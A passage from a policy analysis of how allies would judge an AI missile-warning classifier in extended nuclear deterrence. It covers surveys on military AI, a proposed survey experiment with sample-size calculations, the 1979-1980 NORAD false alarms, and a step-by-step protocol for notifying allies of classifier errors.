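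An official could therefore use the expert figure as an early warning, since it is normally low and has room to rise. But it can also rise for reasons unconnected with the guarantor. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports from a newer American survey that support for nuclear weapons in either country could grow rapidly if the other moved first. CSIS presented new surveys of Japanese and South Korean elites that month, and its *The Future of Extended Deterrence* (2026) lists the pressures CSIS had in mind, which do not include AI: the wars in Europe and the Middle East, uncertainty about the United States, China's rise and North Korea's nuclear build-up.

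### What people think of military AI

None of these polls shows whether software affects confidence. The largest recent study of opinion on military AI, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), comes closer, though it doesn't cover nuclear weapons. It surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images, and three were lethal. In each group, the uses ranged from AI advising a person to AI acting alone.

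In every country people preferred the non-lethal uses, and liked least a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Only the British average for that system, 3.89, fell below 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper also gives the middle as 3.5, which would put every average above it.)

The best predictor of a person's answers was their view of AI in general. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for its military uses, compared with 0.17 for each extra point on a scale of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made no difference to the overall score, though it did lower support for the fully autonomous weapon. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought their side could not do without such a dangerous technology,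 but Jungherr and colleagues could not test that explanation.

A poll asking allied citizens whether they trust AI in American nuclear warning would mostly measure their opinion of AI. The study gives some hope of separating that opinion from trust in the United States, because such trust was linked to support for military AI only among Americans and Britons, and only weakly. But the study left out Japan and South Korea and did not specify whose military was using the software, so it cannot show how people feel about AI used by the country that protects them.

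### An experiment that isolates the software

An experiment can answer that by randomly giving people different descriptions of the same guarantor. People who distrust Washington will then be spread evenly across the groups, and any difference in the answers should come from the text. Everyone would first read that the United States has promised to defend their country, that officers in a warning centre check signs of a missile attack, and that the president decides how to respond. The texts would then differ:

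| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| No AI | "The centre's software follows fixed rules that engineers wrote. It does not use AI. The United States has not published how it tests the software." |
| Undisclosed AI | "The centre's software uses AI. The United States has not published how it tests the software or what the AI does." |
| AI with published procedures | "The centre's software uses AI to separate possible attacks from harmless events. The United States has published how it tests the software and who can refuse a new version." |

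Every group reads about the officers' check because, if only the last group did, a rise in confidence could come from the check and not from publication. Likewise, the group without AI has to read that the tests are unpublished. Otherwise, comparing it with the undisclosed-AI group would confuse the effect of AI with the effect of secrecy. Researchers with more money should add a fourth group that reads about published procedures for software without AI, to see whether publication helps regardless of the technology.

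Afterwards each person would estimate how likely the United States is to respond if someone attacks their country with nuclear weapons, and how likely it is to take nuclear action by mistake when nobody has attacked. A single question about "confidence" would hide a result in which AI eased the fear of abandonment and increased the fear of entrapment. Finally, each person should say who makes the decision in the system described, because some people will see the word "AI" and assume that a machine fires the missiles.

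**How many people.** Suppose half of the group without AI say they are confident, and the researchers want to be able to detect a difference of 5 points. That is about the size of the effect that Webley-Brown and Sukin found for a polarised American public. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points (80 per cent power). The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half say yes. Three groups need about 4,710 people. Smaller differences become expensive very quickly:

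| People per group | Total for three groups | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 1,000 | 10.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6.3 points |
| 1,570 | 4,710 | 5 points |
| 4,360 | 13,080 | 3 points |

A national poll of 1,000 people, split three ways, would therefore miss anything much smaller than the 12-point effect that Schwartz and Horowitz found for an enemy's automated launch. A warning classifier is a much less drastic use of automation, so its effect is probably smaller. To test all three pairs of groups and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, researchers need about 2,100 people in each group. They should report a null result with its margin of error, which is about 3.5 points either way at 1,570 per group, so that readers don't take "no significant difference" to mean "no effect".

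Random assignment does not make the sample representative. Gallup's August poll had a response rate of 9.5 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Poll finds 65 percent of South Koreans support nuclear armament amid war fears*. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, so the gap between groups is more trustworthy than the overall level of confidence. The undisclosed-AI text also tells respondents that there is AI, while real allies often only suspect it. Saying that the software "may use AI" would reduce this problem but not remove it entirely.

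### What a public sample cannot show about officials

The people a guarantor most needs to reassure are perhaps a few dozen staff in an allied defence ministry. They know how warning works, some have clearances, and they will still be dealing with the guarantor next year. The South Korean gap between 34 and 76 per cent, like the MPs' answers in Schwartz and Horowitz's study, shows how much a public sample's views can differ from theirs. Surveying officials is also difficult, because they may answer strategically, for instance by exaggerating their doubts to get another bomber visit, and no ministry has 1,570 nuclear specialists to survey.

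A small group can still be useful if each official reads more than one version, in random order, and makes a decision about each, such as whether to staff the warning desk overnight. Suppose 40 officials read one version in which the procedures are secret and another in which they are published. Ten would drop the night shift only when the procedures are published, two would drop it only when they are secret, and the other 28 would make the same decision both times. If publication made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the 12 who changed their decision would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. A group this small would not reveal a subtler effect, and officials who have seen both versions will guess what the researchers are testing.

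Outside the experiment, too, an ally's decisions are better evidence than its opinions. An official judging a real ally should look at whether it cancelled the night shift, kept sending its radar data, or began paying for its own warning satellite. Each could have another cause, such as a budget cut, so several that suggest the same conclusion are stronger evidence than one.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

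System failures are the hardest test of allies' confidence. On 9 November 1979, NORAD reported a false Soviet attack, which also appeared on screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers ruled out an attack within minutes.

Canadians serving in NORAD could have known of the alarm at once. The press reported it within about a day, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter about it within a week. None of the accounts cited here describes an official notice to other allies before the newspapers reported the alarm, so most allied governments probably learned of it from the press.

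On 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD's own displays showed no attack. Investigators blamed a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar, which had put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Engineers left the equipment running to try to catch the fault, and it produced another false warning on 6 June. An ally that had been told about the first error would have recognised the second.

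Allied governments carried on much as before. Less than five weeks after the 1979 alarm, NATO ministers agreed to station 572 new American missiles in western Europe. Canada renewed the NORAD agreement for five years in March 1981. Neither decision is strong evidence of confidence in the warning system, because NATO had been preparing the missile decision for about two years and Canada had no other way to watch its northern approaches. Governments may have had private doubts they saw no use in airing. The records support only the conclusion that false warnings which officers caught in minutes did not break an alliance facing a threat it took seriously.

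### Telling allies about an error in the classifier

Some allies would receive the classifier's alerts automatically, so the guarantor could not keep a false alarm from them. They would first ask whether it could happen again that night. The steps below address that question first and the cause later. The times are suggestions.

1. **Within two minutes of rejecting the alert**, the duty officer cancels it on the same line that carried it and says what the guarantor's forces have done. If bombers started their engines, the ally should hear it before an adversary's satellites or a journalist's source reveals it.
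2. **Within an hour**, the warning centre tells the ally whether the fault is still present. If it is, the centre switches to the older rule-based software or marks every alert of that kind as doubtful.
3. **The same day**, if forces moved visibly, the guarantor tells the adversary that the alarm was false. Allies should know the message is going out.
4. **Within 24 hours**, cleared staff of the affected allies get a written notice with the software version, the region, the interim measures and the time of the next update. It leaves out any cause that engineers have not confirmed. A wrong first explanation is hard to take back.
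5. **By the second day**, the consultation body hears that an error occurred and that the centre has contained it. A short public statement should be ready from the first hour, in case the story gets out as quickly as it did in 1979.
6. **Within 30 days**, engineers from both sides replay the recorded tracks through the model whose fingerprint the ally holds, and agree on the cause.
7. **After the correction has passed its tests**, the guarantor publishes a plain description of the error and what it changed.

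An error that raised no alarm is more awkward to handle. Suppose a monthly review finds that the classifier labelled an adversary's test launch as debris, and nobody outside the centre knows. The guarantor should tell the ally within 24 hours, even though it could correct the model quietly. If the ally later found the launch in its own radar recordings, it would wonder what else the guarantor had not disclosed.

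### Prompt notice against the risk of exposing a weakness

A guarantor can warn allies about a fault before it is fixed without describing it. The first notice could say "Treat alerts from the northern sector as doubtful until Friday", which gives allies enough to act on. The guarantor can withhold the kind of error until engineers have fixed the fault, which addresses the main argument for waiting, that a notice would reveal a weakness in the defences while it still exists.

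Rough numbers support telling allies about a false alarm quickly, before the fault is corrected. Suppose the correction takes ten days and the fault has a 10 per cent chance of recurring each day. The chance of at least one more false alarm in that time is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The earlier illustration put the chance of a leak from one government at 1 per cent a year, which is about 0.03 per cent over ten days. Even if a fresh secret were 50 times as likely to leak, the chance would be about 1.4 per cent, and the adversary would have only days to use the information before the correction.

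The decision to tell an ally is closer when the flaw could cause the system to miss an attack. An adversary gains more from a blind spot than from a false alarm, and the ally can do less about it. The ally should still be told, because it can put its own radar crews on closer watch, but a sudden change in the radar's routine might alert the adversary. If engineers can correct the model within hours, they should do that first and send the notice the same day. If the cause is a satellite sensor that will take years to replace, only a handful of the ally's staff should know the details, and the two governments should agree on a change of routine that looks ordinary.

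Prompt notice also embarrasses the guarantor somewhat, and officials under pressure may describe that embarrassment as a security risk. A useful check is to require anyone who wants to delay a notice to write down what an adversary could do with it and the date by which the danger will have passed.

### When an ally trusts too much

A guarantor that handles all this well may end up with an ally that no longer worries, which is good only if the system is reliable enough to justify that confidence. Suppose the classifier's true false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, or about ten false alarms a year. One ally has received excellent briefings and believes the rate is 0.01 per cent. Another has heard little and thinks it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 per cent. The doubtful ally is better informed because its range includes the true rate, and it pays for a night shift that it turns out to need. The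 trusting ally has sent its night staff home and, on the earlier assumptions about attacks and detection, will overestimate the chance that an alert is real by a factor of about a hundred.

Surveys cannot catch this, since the trusting ally would score higher on every measure of confidence. Instead, the guarantor can ask the ally's duty staff once a year to predict how many false alarms will come from their region and how long the guarantor will take to explain one. The two governments then compare the predictions with what happened. If the staff expected one false alarm in ten years and had two in the first, the chance of that under their own estimate was about one in 200, and they should discard the estimate. A year with no false alarms is much weaker evidence. A good classifier would produce that result, but one that averaged a false alarm a year would also produce it more than a third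 of the time.
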